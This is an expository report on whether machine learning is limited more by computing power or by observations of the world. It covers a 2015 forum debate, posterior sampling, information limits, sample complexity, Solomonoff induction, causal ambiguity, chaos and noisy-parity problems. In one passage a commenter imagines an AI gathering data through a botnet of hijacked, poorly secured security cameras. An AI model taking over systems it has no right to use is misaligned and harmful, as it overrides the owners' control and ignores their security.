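# Whether an AI's learning is limited by computing power or by the data it can gather from the world

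## The question and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out how to do a task from examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for that task. The product is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. It requires both examples and computing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, and a developer can run short of either.

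How fast artificial intelligence can improve depends partly on whether computing power or data is the main limit on its learning. A company can add computing power by buying more chips, but somebody has to point a camera, question a patient or wait for a chemical reaction to finish to add observations of the world. If computing power is the main limit, a system with much more of it could become much more capable without waiting for anything outside the data centre, whereas a system limited mainly by observations would spend a good deal of its time waiting for them. People argued about this before today's language models existed, and a short exchange on an internet forum in 2015 sets out the main positions clearly.

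### An exchange from 2015

The exchange took place in the comments on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay by Richard Loosemore, who builds AI systems, on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In the essay and an earlier conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he argued that the well-known stories in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something monstrous are logically incoherent. Nothing below depends on whether he was right, because the commenters had moved on to another subject.

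One commenter held that intelligence is a function of how many operations a machine performs per second, how much memory it has, and how well it compresses and generalises, meaning how well it finds short patterns that cover many cases. On this view, a general-purpose AI that keeps getting more processors and storage will eventually become something dangerously close to superintelligence, an intellect well beyond the human. The commenter offered beginners an analogy from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the learner's assumptions before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, a set of updated probabilities. When the algebra is too hard, a computer can draw thousands of random values from the posterior and summarise those. More computing allows more draws, so the commenter argued that it can always bring the estimates a little closer to the real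 probabilities.

Critics first objected to the computing time, and one said that the improvement would take exponentially more of it. The commenter answered that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of draws, but conceded that accuracy improves more slowly. Both sides had a point, because each further correct decimal place takes about a hundred times as many draws, so computing time grows exponentially with the number of correct digits.

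The more serious objection was that the analogy treats two different samples as one. The first is the original data, drawn from reality, and its size is fixed: "additional computational power will NOT get you more samples from reality." The second is the set of random draws that the computer makes during the calculation, which can be any size. More draws bring the estimate closer to the answer that the original data imply, but getting closer to the truth requires more original data. The first commenter accepted this, agreed that past some point a learner needs more "empirical/sensory data", and said that the analogy had never been a full account of a real AI system.

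A commenter replied with a third position, agreeing that the fixed sample fairly describes a human being or a machine confined to one robot body, but adding that even there the ceiling might be far above human level. The cleverest people get much more out of roughly the same sensory input than the least clever do, which suggested to the commenter that the amount of input is not what holds people back. A system that can add to its own sensors and effectors (its means of acting on the world) might not face a fixed sample at all. It could be CPU-bound (roughly, short of processing) or I/O-bound (roughly, short of input), and the commenter did not think anyone understood the problem well enough to say which. The commenter's first example, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) interpreting the pictures from every badly secured security camera in the world, would almost certainly be short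 of processing.

The comparison between people shows that learners can differ in what they learn from similar input. Brains may differ in their built-in assumptions or learning methods as well as in raw computing power, so the comparison does not establish that computing power explains the difference. It also leaves open whether more input would have helped everyone.

The objector replied that the original claim had been about pure computing power, and that building sensors is "an entirely different ball game". The other side answered that an AI's sensors need not be physical, since the word covers any channel of input or output, including a web crawler or an edit to Wikipedia. The objector granted this but added that nobody reaches a breakthrough in nanomachines by crawling the web very fast. The two remarks are compatible, because a crawler brings in data that is new to the system but cannot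 supply a measurement that nobody has made and recorded. How far a machine can multiply its sensors in practice depends on the evidence from robots, vehicles and laboratories.

*Observations* are data that reached the learner from outside, such as the pages a crawler fetches. A *computed sample* consists of draws, simulations or texts that a machine generates from what it already has, such as a million simulated coin flips. More computing can enlarge a computed sample without limit, but it does not add observations.

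### Sixty heads in a hundred flips

A coin example makes the distinction exact. Suppose someone flips a possibly biased coin 100 times and sees 60 heads, and that the prior is uniform, meaning that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the first flip. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the posterior has mean *m* = (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3). Here the mean is 61/102, or 0.598, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.048. The coin's true chance of heads lies between 0.50 and 0.69 with roughly 95 per cent probability.

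Suppose the statistician does not know the formula and has a computer make 10,000 independent draws from the posterior. The average of the draws will miss the exact mean by about 0.048 divided by the square root of 10,000, which is 0.0005. This is called the Monte Carlo standard error, because methods that compute with random draws are known as Monte Carlo methods. A million draws would reduce it to 0.00005. The 0.048 would not change, because it measures the uncertainty that remains after 100 flips.

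| Flips (60% heads) | Computed draws | Posterior standard deviation | Monte Carlo standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.00005 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.0002 |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

Flips have diminishing returns too, since halving the posterior standard deviation takes about four times as many. But more draws cannot reduce that standard deviation at all. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 flips about 3 times in 100. If this coin is fair, unlimited computing on these flips will still converge on 0.598, although the true probability of heads is 0.5.

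Statisticians have long distinguished the two errors. The University of British Columbia course page *Effective sample size* calls the uncertainty from finite data statistical error, and the further error from the approximation computational error. Andrew Gelman, in *Markov chain Monte Carlo standard errors* (2007), complained about a paper that gave an estimate as 23.23 with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.04 but left out the posterior standard deviation, which he would have wanted. He added that the posterior standard deviation limits how precisely the mean is worth computing, so applied work can often manage with fewer draws. In the coin example, the typical error of an estimate from *N* independent draws, counting both sources, is 0.048 times the square root of 1 + 1/*N*, so 100 draws already bring it within half a per cent of the smallest error that any amount of computing could reach.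 *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* gives the rule of thumb that relative errors below 1 per cent are typically negligible, so two significant digits usually suffice, and the coin estimate can be reported as 0.60.

The coin example favors the objector, though, because it has only one unknown and a short formula extracts everything the flips contain about it. A better or longer analysis of the same photograph or library might keep finding new things for a long time. How much a fixed set of observations can settle is a separate question with its own mathematics.

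### Two meanings of "bound"

In computing, a program is CPU-bound when its running time depends mainly on the speed of the central processing unit, the part of the computer that does the calculating. It is I/O-bound when it spends most of its time waiting for input or output, such as from a disk, a network or a person at a keyboard. Searching for large prime numbers is CPU-bound because it needs almost no input. Copying photographs from an old disk is I/O-bound, so a processor twice as fast would barely shorten the copying time. Programmers can often tell which kind of program they have by comparing processor time with elapsed time. If a job takes ten minutes but uses only three seconds of processor time, it spent nearly all of the ten minutes waiting.

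In these cases the input already exists, so the limit only causes delay. A learner with too few observations may end up with a worse answer, however long it runs. The borrowed terms have therefore come to cover both limits on how quickly a system finishes and limits on how good its answer can be.

The throughput sense stays close to the original. It measures data in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, or a single 0 or 1 in a computer's memory. Suppose data arrive at *r* bits a second, the program needs *c* operations to process each bit, and the machine can perform *F* operations a second. Keeping up takes *c* × *r* operations a second. The machine is compute-limited if *c* × *r* exceeds *F*, because unread data pile up, and data-limited if *c* × *r* is smaller than *F*, because the processor is idle some of the time.

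To apply the formula to the commenter's camera botnet, suppose, for illustration, that a million cameras each send a million bits a second and that interpreting the pictures takes a thousand operations per bit. Then *r* is 10¹² bits a second, and the task needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the botnet can perform only 10¹⁴, it is CPU-bound in the sense that it can interpret only a tenth of the data it receives.

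In the marginal sense, a learner is compute-limited if slightly more computing would improve the quality of its results more than slightly more observations would, and data-limited if the extra observations would help more. Each improvement is measured from the learner's current state, with the other resource unchanged.

The two senses can give opposite answers. Suppose a system has to estimate the average height of a country's adults from video of ten of them, chosen at random. Adults' heights differ with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, and each video frame gives a person's height with an independent error of 2 centimetres. Ten cameras together send 300 frames a second, at a million bits a frame, and measuring a height takes a thousand operations per bit. Processing every frame would take 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second, but the machine can perform only 3 × 10¹⁰. It can therefore read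 only one frame in ten, which makes it compute-limited by the throughput test.

After 100 seconds the machine has read 3,000 frames. The variance of its estimate is 7²/10 + 2²/3,000, so its typical error is the square root of that, 2.214 centimetres. Ten percent more computing, enough to read 3,300 frames, lowers the error by about 0.00003 centimetres. Ten times the computing, enough to read every frame, lowers it by about 0.0003 centimetres. Filming an eleventh person, while still reading only 3,000 frames in total, lowers it by 0.10 centimetres. By the marginal test, the system is far more limited by data than by computing, even though nine-tenths of its frames go unread, because those frames show the same ten people.

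Neither test measures a fixed property of a machine. The throughput test takes *c* as given, but *c* depends on the method. A computer that receives one telescope image a day and analyses it in an hour is idle for the other 23. If it switches to a more thorough analysis that takes 100 hours an image, the same computer with the same telescope falls further behind every day. If the thorough analysis also reveals far more than a second daily image would, the earlier idle time was a sign of an undemanding program and little evidence of a shortage of data.

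The marginal sense is more useful for asking what limits learning, so from here on this report uses "compute-limited" and "data-limited" in that sense unless the context is clearly about throughput. The 2015 commenters used both senses without saying so, the throughput sense in the botnet example and the marginal sense in the remark about clever and less clever people.

### Measuring the result for language models

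A marginal comparison needs a measure of how good the result is. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the usual measure is loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. Lower loss is better. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in training it learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next. In the standard version of loss, the error for each token is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the error is measured in bits, so a token assigned a probability of 1/4 has an error of 2 bits, and one assigned 1/2 has an error of 1 bit. Many papers use natural logarithms, which make every figure about 0.69 times as large.

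Text that people wrote counts as secondhand observations for such a model, because the writers had seen something of the world, while text that the model writes is a computed sample.

Even with an agreed measure, the comparison depends on whether the increases are equal in percentage or in cost. Suppose that 10% more computing would lower a model's loss by 0.010 and cost $1 million, while 10% more text would lower it by 0.020 and cost $4 million. The model is data-limited if we compare equal percentage increases, but computing lowers the loss more per million dollars, by 0.010 against 0.005. The answer can also change as the model grows, because each further addition of the same resource usually helps less.

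### Bandwidth and latency

Observations can be scarce because of low bandwidth or high latency, and a count of bits per second does not separate the two. Bandwidth is how many bits of observation arrive per second. Latency is how long a single observation or experiment takes to give a result.

Suppose a plant breeder wants an apple with a particular flavour, and a seedling takes five years to bear fruit. Cameras on 10,000 trees would give the breeder enormous bandwidth, but the first taste would still come after five years. Planting more trees helps when the questions are independent, because the breeder can try 10,000 crosses in the same five years. It helps much less when each cross depends on the result of the last, since four generations in sequence take twenty years however many trees the orchard has. The objector's remark about nanomachines is partly about this kind of latency.

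Computing may still shorten the breeding. If a better analysis of the fruit the breeder already has led to a choice of parents that achieved in two generations what would otherwise take four, it would save ten years without making any tree grow faster.

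## What a fixed set of observations can settle

The 100 coin flips limited what could be learned from them, however much computing was used. The same is true of photographs, medical records and libraries, although no short formula gives their limits. A learner that could instantly check every hypothesis against every observation would face only these limits, and several theorems show what it still could not learn.

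### One bit of data, at most one bit of information

Suppose a ring is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 numbered boxes, and someone who knows where it is answers yes-or-no questions truthfully. Asking whether the ring is in boxes 1 to 512 halves the possibilities, whether the answer is yes or no. Each such halving is one bit of information, so finding the ring takes ten bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

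A question can also split the boxes unevenly. If a fraction *p* of the boxes would make the answer yes, then a yes leaves only that fraction and supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, while a no supplies log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits. Weighting each answer by its probability gives the expected information:

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

The sum is largest when *p* is 1/2, where it equals one bit. Asking whether the ring is in box 7 supplies only 0.011 bits on average, because a yes supplies all ten bits but has one chance in 1,024, and a no supplies just 0.0014 bits. A surprising answer can therefore supply far more than one bit, but no learner can count on getting one.

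Expected gains add up, so *n* bits of data supply at most *n* bits of information on average, and singling out one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses takes at least *k* informative bits. A counting argument gives the same limit. A string of *n* zeros and ones has 2ⁿ possible values, and a learner can attach one answer to each, so it can name at most 2ⁿ different hypotheses. If 2ᵏ hypotheses are equally likely and *k* is larger than *n*, it names the right one with probability at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With 20 bits of data and 2³⁰ hypotheses, that is 1 in 1,024. The argument doesn't depend on computing time, so the limit applies to every learner.

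Each bit of real data usually supplies much less than one bit of information. A yes-or-no sensor that is wrong 11 per cent of the time supplies at most half a bit per reading, so the learner needs at least twice as many readings as it would from a perfect sensor. A second copy of a file supplies no new information. A one-megabyte photograph has about eight million bits, but some are redundant because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and most of the rest are irrelevant to most questions.

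The count of *k* bits also depends on the hypotheses being equally likely at the start. A learner that initially gives the right box a probability of 1/4 needs only two more bits, however many other boxes share the remaining 3/4. A good prior can therefore replace a lot of data, but the learner has to get that prior from somewhere, such as its own earlier observations or its designer's.

### Why processing adds nothing

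A computer can turn data into many things other than a guess, such as a chart, a simulation or a long report. The data processing inequality covers all of them. Let *W* be the fact about the world that someone wants to know, *D* the data, and *A* the output of any analysis of the data. The inequality is

*I*(*W*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I*(*W*; *D*), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing *D* reduces uncertainty about *W*. It holds whenever *A* depends on *W* only through *D*. The analysis may use random numbers, but only ones that have no connection with *W*.

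To prove this, suppose an analyst has both the data and the output. The output adds nothing to what she can know about *W*, because anyone with the data could have run the same program with the same kind of random numbers. She can therefore learn exactly as much about *W* from the data alone as from both together. Discarding the data cannot increase what she can learn, so she can learn at most as much from the output alone as from the data.

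An analysis loses no information when it keeps everything relevant to the question. Reducing the 100 coin flips to "60 heads" loses nothing about the coin's bias, because the order of the flips doesn't matter, whereas reducing them to "more heads than tails" loses a good deal. Simulating more flips can't add information about the coin. Suppose a computer simulates a million flips using a heads probability of 0.598, estimated from those 100 flips. Someone who sees only the simulated flips can learn at most what the original 100 contained. If they mistake the simulated flips for real ones, they will think they know the bias to within about 0.0005, which is roughly a hundred times more precise than the original flips justify.

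Software that makes a blurred number plate readable does not create information by computing. If its makers trained it on a million other photographs of number plates, those photographs count as data too. Otherwise, the plate was already recoverable from the blurred picture, and the software only seems to add information because the person looking at the picture could not read it unaided.

### How many examples are enough

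In much learning, the goal is a good enough rule rather than the one true hypothesis. A spam filter, for example, is useful if it is nearly always right. Learning theorists therefore fix two small numbers, ε and δ, and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. They call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and the number of examples it takes is the sample complexity.

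Suppose that the learner has a list of |*H*| candidate rules, that one of them never errs, and that the examples come independently from the same source as the later cases. The learner sees *m* examples with their correct labels and picks any rule that fits them all. A bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than ε of cases, fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is itself below e^(−ε*m*). The list holds at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). That chance is at most δ once

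*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 2¹⁰⁰ rules and both ε and δ at 0.01, the two logarithms are 69.3 and 4.6, and the formula gives about 7,400 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 more. The formula doesn't include the computation needed to check the rules, and no real computer could check 2¹⁰⁰ of them one at a time.

The 7,400 examples are sufficient, but a better method might manage with fewer. To prove that a number of examples is necessary, a theorist has to construct a situation in which every method fails with fewer. One construction uses two rules that agree on all the common cases and disagree on a single rare case, which occurs with probability just above ε. Until the rare case appears among the examples, the data are identical under both rules, so a fixed method gives the same answer under both and is wrong under one. The probability that the rare case is missing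 from all *m* examples is about (1 − ε)ᵐ, so keeping the risk of failure below δ takes at least ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples, or about 456 here.

Another lower bound depends on how flexible the list of rules is. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of cases that the rules in the list can label in every possible way. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules has a VC dimension of at most 100. Suppose a small probability is spread over *d* − 1 rare cases with unrelated labels. The learner can only guess the labels of cases it has not seen, so it needs at least (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples, about 309 if *d* is 100. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, takes both lower bounds from papers published in 1989 and proves that the number of examples needed matches them up to a constant factor. His learner takes a majority vote among many rules, each fitted to a different overlapping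 part of the data, and succeeds with a number of examples proportional to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε. Earlier general guarantees had an extra logarithmic factor.

For 2¹⁰⁰ rules with a VC dimension of 100, the number of examples needed in the worst case, when they come from the least favourable source, is between 456 and about 7,400. A learner might do well with a few dozen examples from an easier source, so the lower bound does not show that any particular practical task needs hundreds.

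Statisticians also derive lower bounds on error directly from mutual information, usually with Fano's inequality. If a learner has to name one of *M* equally likely hypotheses and the data contain *I* bits about which is true, it fails with probability at least 1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂*M*. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and 49 bits, it fails at least half the time.

Hidden groups in a network give a clearer example. Suppose that each pair among a million people are friends with probability 1/2, except that 20 secretly chosen people are all friends with one another. A random network of this size contains about 10⁴⁴ groups of 20 mutual friends by chance, so even an unlimited computer that listed them all could not tell which one was planted. *Inferring Hidden Structures in Random Graphs* (Huleihel, 2022) derives limits of this kind for hidden patterns of any shape. The limits apply to all algorithms, and the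 paper also gives exhaustive-search algorithms that essentially reach them, so they are known quite exactly in this setting.

### Solomonoff's universal learner

All the PAC bounds start from a list of rules that somebody has chosen. Without such a list, learning from examples fails. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, then for each labelling that fits the examples, another fits just as well but gives the opposite label to an unseen case. The learner is therefore right about unseen cases half the time, no better than a coin toss. Theorists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. A learner needs a prior that favours some hypotheses over others, and the difficulty is finding one that does not exclude the truth.

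Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior over every hypothesis a computer program could express. The prior relies on Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed general-purpose computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a thousand nines in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A very short program can print the nines, but a program that prints the random number has to contain all its digits.

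Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme is a program that gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence. Its initial weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so a program one bit longer starts with half the weight. Complicated hypotheses therefore start with much less weight than simple ones, but every hypothesis that a computer can express starts with some. As each bit of the real sequence arrives, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave the bit. It predicts the next bit by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by their current weights. One can get the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, by feeding random coin flips to the computer as its program and measuring how often the output begins with the bits observed so far.

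The reason this works is easiest to see when the true source is a program that always produces the same sequence. Suppose its shortest version is one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, long. It starts with a weight of 2⁻⁸¹⁹² and keeps all of it, because its predictions are always right. The learner makes a mistake when it gives the wrong bit the higher probability. Programs with at least half the total weight were then wrong too, and they drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less, at least halves with every mistake, and cannot fall below 2⁻⁸¹⁹². So the learner makes at most 8,192 mistakes, the program's length in bits, even if the sequence goes on for ever.

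Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends the result to sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true source, and measure each prediction by the squared difference between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability. The expected total of these errors, over an endless sequence, is less than

*K*(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

For a one-kilobyte program, this bound is about 5,678 plus the constant. If the constant is small, the learner's typical error can exceed 0.1 on fewer than 568,000 steps, which at one bit per step is only about 71 kilobytes of data. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

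The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can follow a simple pattern for a billion steps and then switch to a complicated one, and the learner will make most of its errors after the switch. A single observation can also sometimes prevent nearly all later errors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description is about a million bits long. At first the bound allows errors in proportion to a million bits, but after one complete copy of the picture it allows very few, because a short program can copy what has already appeared.

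The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so the choice of machine is in effect part of the prior. For any string, someone could design a machine on which its shortest program is one bit long. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. This hardly matters for very long sequences, but a two-kilobyte translator would triple the bound for the one-kilobyte source. The *Treatise* assumes that natural machines have short translators and concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

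### No computer can run it

Solomonoff's learner requires the weights of infinitely many programs. Some of these programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them in advance. A computer can approach the prior probability of a sequence from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have produced the sequence so far, but it cannot find out how close its total is to the true value.

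The predictions are even harder to compute, because each is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimate can move up or down as the computation continues. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which deals with an idealised decision-maker with a similar prior, classes Solomonoff's predictions as limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but the user never learns when it has settled. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) supplies the proofs, including one by contradiction. If a computer could calculate the predictions exactly, someone could write a program that works out each prediction and then outputs the bit to which the learner assigns the lower probability. The learner would be wrong about every bit of this computable sequence, but by Solomonoff's theorem it makes only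 finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence.

Any real predictor can therefore only approximate Solomonoff's, and the approximation may lose the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) bound the extra squared error in terms of η, the approximation's extra prediction loss in bits over the whole sequence, averaged over all possible sources according to their prior weights. Averaged in the same way, the extra squared error is at most proportional to η. For a single source, though, it can be as large as η × 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor, and they prove that for each of infinitely many sources, some approximation has an error this large.

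Li and Teng prove the bad case by constructing a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a single opening that the prior makes very unlikely. After that opening, it gives both possible bits a probability of 1/2 for the next *N* steps. If the opening has a prior probability of *q*, this adds at most *q* × *N* bits to the predictor's average loss, which may be negligible. But if a source always begins with that opening, the predictor makes all *N* bad predictions. For a source with a one-kilobyte program, 2ᴷ is about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so even a minute average shortfall leaves no useful guarantee. Li and Teng connect this to the way language models can score well on broad benchmarks and poorly in rare situations. Their theorem allows for such a pattern but does not show that any existing model has this fault, since a practical approximation need not fail exactly where failure would be worst.

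### Identical observations, different causes

Solomonoff's bound applies to predicting further observations from the same source. It doesn't cover predictions of what would happen if somebody interfered with the source, and more observations of the same kind may not help with those at all.

Suppose a farmer photographs the inside of a barn once a night, at a random moment. The lamp is on in half of the photographs, and the hen is awake in half. In 80 per cent of them, either the lamp is on and the hen is awake, or the lamp is off and the hen is asleep. Perhaps the lamp comes on at random on half the nights and its light wakes the hen, so that the hen's state follows the lamp's 80 per cent of the time. Or perhaps the hen wakes at random on half the nights and treads on the switch, so that the lamp's state follows the hen's 80 per cent of the time.

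| | If the light wakes the hen | If the hen works the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with lamp on, hen awake | 40% | 40% |
| Photographs with lamp off, hen asleep | 40% | 40% |
| Photographs with lamp on, hen asleep | 10% | 10% |
| Photographs with lamp off, hen awake | 10% | 10% |
| Nights the hen is awake if the farmer turns the lamp on himself | 80% | 50% |

Each photograph is equally probable under both explanations, so even a billion photographs would not change the odds between them. A learner that predicted the next photograph as well as possible would still not know whether removing the lamp would let the hen sleep. Statisticians call the causal direction non-identifiable from data of this kind. A learner that prefers simplicity might favour one explanation, but that preference would come from its prior.

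The farmer could settle the matter fairly quickly by switching on the lamp himself and then looking at the hen. If the two explanations began as equally likely, one night's result would supply about 0.07 bits on average, and a few dozen nights would normally leave little doubt. A film showing whether the light or the hen's movement came first would also help, as would anything the learner already knew about hens. In some other problems, measurements of a third variable can separate the causal explanations without any experiment. The photographs in this example contain no such information, and more computing cannot add it.

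### Small errors that grow

Chaos also limits learning. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states soon become very different, so a small error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. This happens even if the learner knows the system's laws perfectly and calculates without error.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, that the measured starting temperatures are off by 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. Going from 0.1 to 6.4 takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts nine days. Measuring ten times more precisely would cut the starting error to 0.01 degrees. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the forecast would last about 14 days, a gain of only five. Another tenfold improvement would bring it to about 19. Errors double 20 times in a month, so extending the forecast by a month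 would require measurements about a million times more precise.

More data help, but each further gain requires far more readings than the last. If forecasters gain precision by averaging independent readings, each additional five days of forecast requires ten times the precision and therefore a hundred times as many readings. If small errors also grow faster than large ones, each tenfold improvement in precision adds less than five days. Archives of past weather can improve the model, but they cannot make up for an imprecise measurement of today's weather. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the general point that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, so the available data will always limit the accuracy of long-range forecasts.

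The limit applies more to particular events than to averages. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next July, but it is easy to forecast that July there will be warmer than January.

### Ceilings and actual learners

Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who infers from growing errors of this kind that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this does not show humans are anywhere near them. The reply is logically correct. A theorem that sets a ceiling on performance does not establish how close a given person or machine is to that ceiling, and the claim that it lies far above human use of data needs separate arguments.

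A short formula reaches the ceiling for the coin, but nobody can calculate the ceiling for a library. It would depend on the shortest program that could account for the text, and no general method can find that program's length. Anyone who finds a shorter description than the best one so far has proved that earlier readers missed something, but a failed search proves very little.

The same asymmetry appears in political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who study human judgement, concluded that large-scale history is too complex to forecast and that the task is "simply impossible". That may be right, but a shared failure is weak evidence that nobody could do better, since everyone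 may have been missing the same thing. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock ran, the best volunteers were as accurate 300 days ahead as the other participants were 100 days ahead, and they did better than intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. So for forecasts less than a year ahead, most forecasters had been much less accurate than the available information allowed. No one knows how much the best volunteers also missed, and their success does not contradict Kahneman and Klein about forecasts over decades.

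## How limited computing power changes what can be learned

The limits described so far apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power. A learner with limited computing power can also have enough observations to answer a question but fail to answer it because computing the answer would take too long.

### A hidden parity rule

Suppose a lamp is wired to an unknown selection of 100 switches. The lamp is on when an odd number of the selected switches are up, and off otherwise. Someone sets all 100 switches at random, records whether the lamp is on, and repeats this many times. The learner has to work out from these examples which switches are wired to the lamp. Theorists call this kind of rule a parity. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰.

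With accurate records, the problem is easy. Each example is an equation with 100 unknowns, one for each switch, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A few more than 100 examples normally give enough equations, and eliminating one unknown at a time solves them in about a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a computer can find any parity from accurate examples in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of switches.

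Now suppose that each record of the lamp has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. Elimination adds equations, which makes errors more likely. The sum of two equations is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, and the sum of eight 49.8 per cent, which is almost as bad as a coin toss.

The learner still doesn't need much data in principle. Each noisy example supplies at most 0.19 bits, so the learner needs at least 530 examples, and 1,000 are plenty. The correct selection will disagree with about 250 of the 1,000 examples, and a typical wrong one with about 500. The chance that any of the 10³⁰ wrong selections disagrees with 300 or fewer is below 1 in 100,000. A computer with unlimited power could therefore count the disagreements for every selection and choose the one with the fewest.

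A desktop computer checking a billion selections a second would take 40 trillion years to do this. It could finish sooner by picking 100 examples, assuming that all their records are correct, solving the equations and testing the solution on the rest. All 100 are correct about once in 3 trillion attempts, so at 100,000 attempts a second this takes about a year. But each additional switch multiplies the expected number of attempts by 4/3, so 200 switches would take 3 trillion times as many attempts as 100.

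Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method that uses far more examples. To apply it here, the learner divides the switches into four blocks of 25. It looks for pairs of examples in which the first block is set identically and adds their equations, which cancels that block. It then repeats this step on the resulting equations to cancel the second block, and again to cancel the third. Each final equation combines eight original examples and involves only the last 25 switches.

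These equations are wrong 49.8 per cent of the time, but if the learner starts with 200 million examples, about 11 million equations remain. The correct selection from the last 25 switches fits about 22,000 more of them than a typical wrong selection does, a gap roughly 13 times the normal chance variation. There are only 34 million selections to compare, and a standard technique scores them all together. The learner then repeats the process for the other blocks.

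| Method, for 100 switches and 25% errors | Examples | Approximate time on a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Check every selection | 1,000 | 40 trillion years |
| Guess 100 correct examples | 1,000 | 1 year |
| Combine examples in blocks | 200 million | Minutes |

The time and the number of examples that the block method needs for *n* switches both grow roughly as 2 to the power of *n*/log *n*. This is slower than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the method also becomes impractical once there are enough switches. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations*, describe it as the fastest known method and write that any improvement "would be considered a breakthrough". *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) gives a method that needs only slightly more than *n* examples, and is slower than the block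 method but faster than checking every selection.

A good prior can reduce the computing a learner needs as well as the data. If the learner knows that only 10 of 1,000 switches matter, about 3 × 10²³ selections remain, which is 78 bits of uncertainty instead of 1,000. According to *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015), when errors are rare, the fastest method then known for such cases takes roughly as many steps as there are ways to choose five switches. That is about 8 trillion steps, which is manageable.

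Limited memory can make learning hard even when every record is correct. Elimination on 100 switches has to store about 100 equations of 100 bits each. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Ran Raz's proof that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches needs exponentially many examples. The result is unusual because it doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

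### Statistical-computational gaps

Noisy parity has a statistical-computational gap, a range in which the data suffice in principle but no known fast (normally polynomial-time) method can use them. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, divide such problems into impossible, possible but apparently hard, and easy ranges.

The hidden group of friends from the previous section shows all three. In that network of a million people, about half of all pairs are friends and groups of up to about 33 mutual friends arise by chance, so nobody could identify the planted group of 20. A planted group of 40 would almost certainly be the only one of its size, so a computer with unlimited power could find it. A planted group of 10,000 is easy to find because each member has about 5,000 extra friends, ten times the normal variation in the number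 of friends. More sophisticated fast methods work down to groups of roughly 1,000, the square root of a million. Between about 40 and somewhere near 1,000, the network contains enough information to identify the group, but nobody knows a fast general way to find it.

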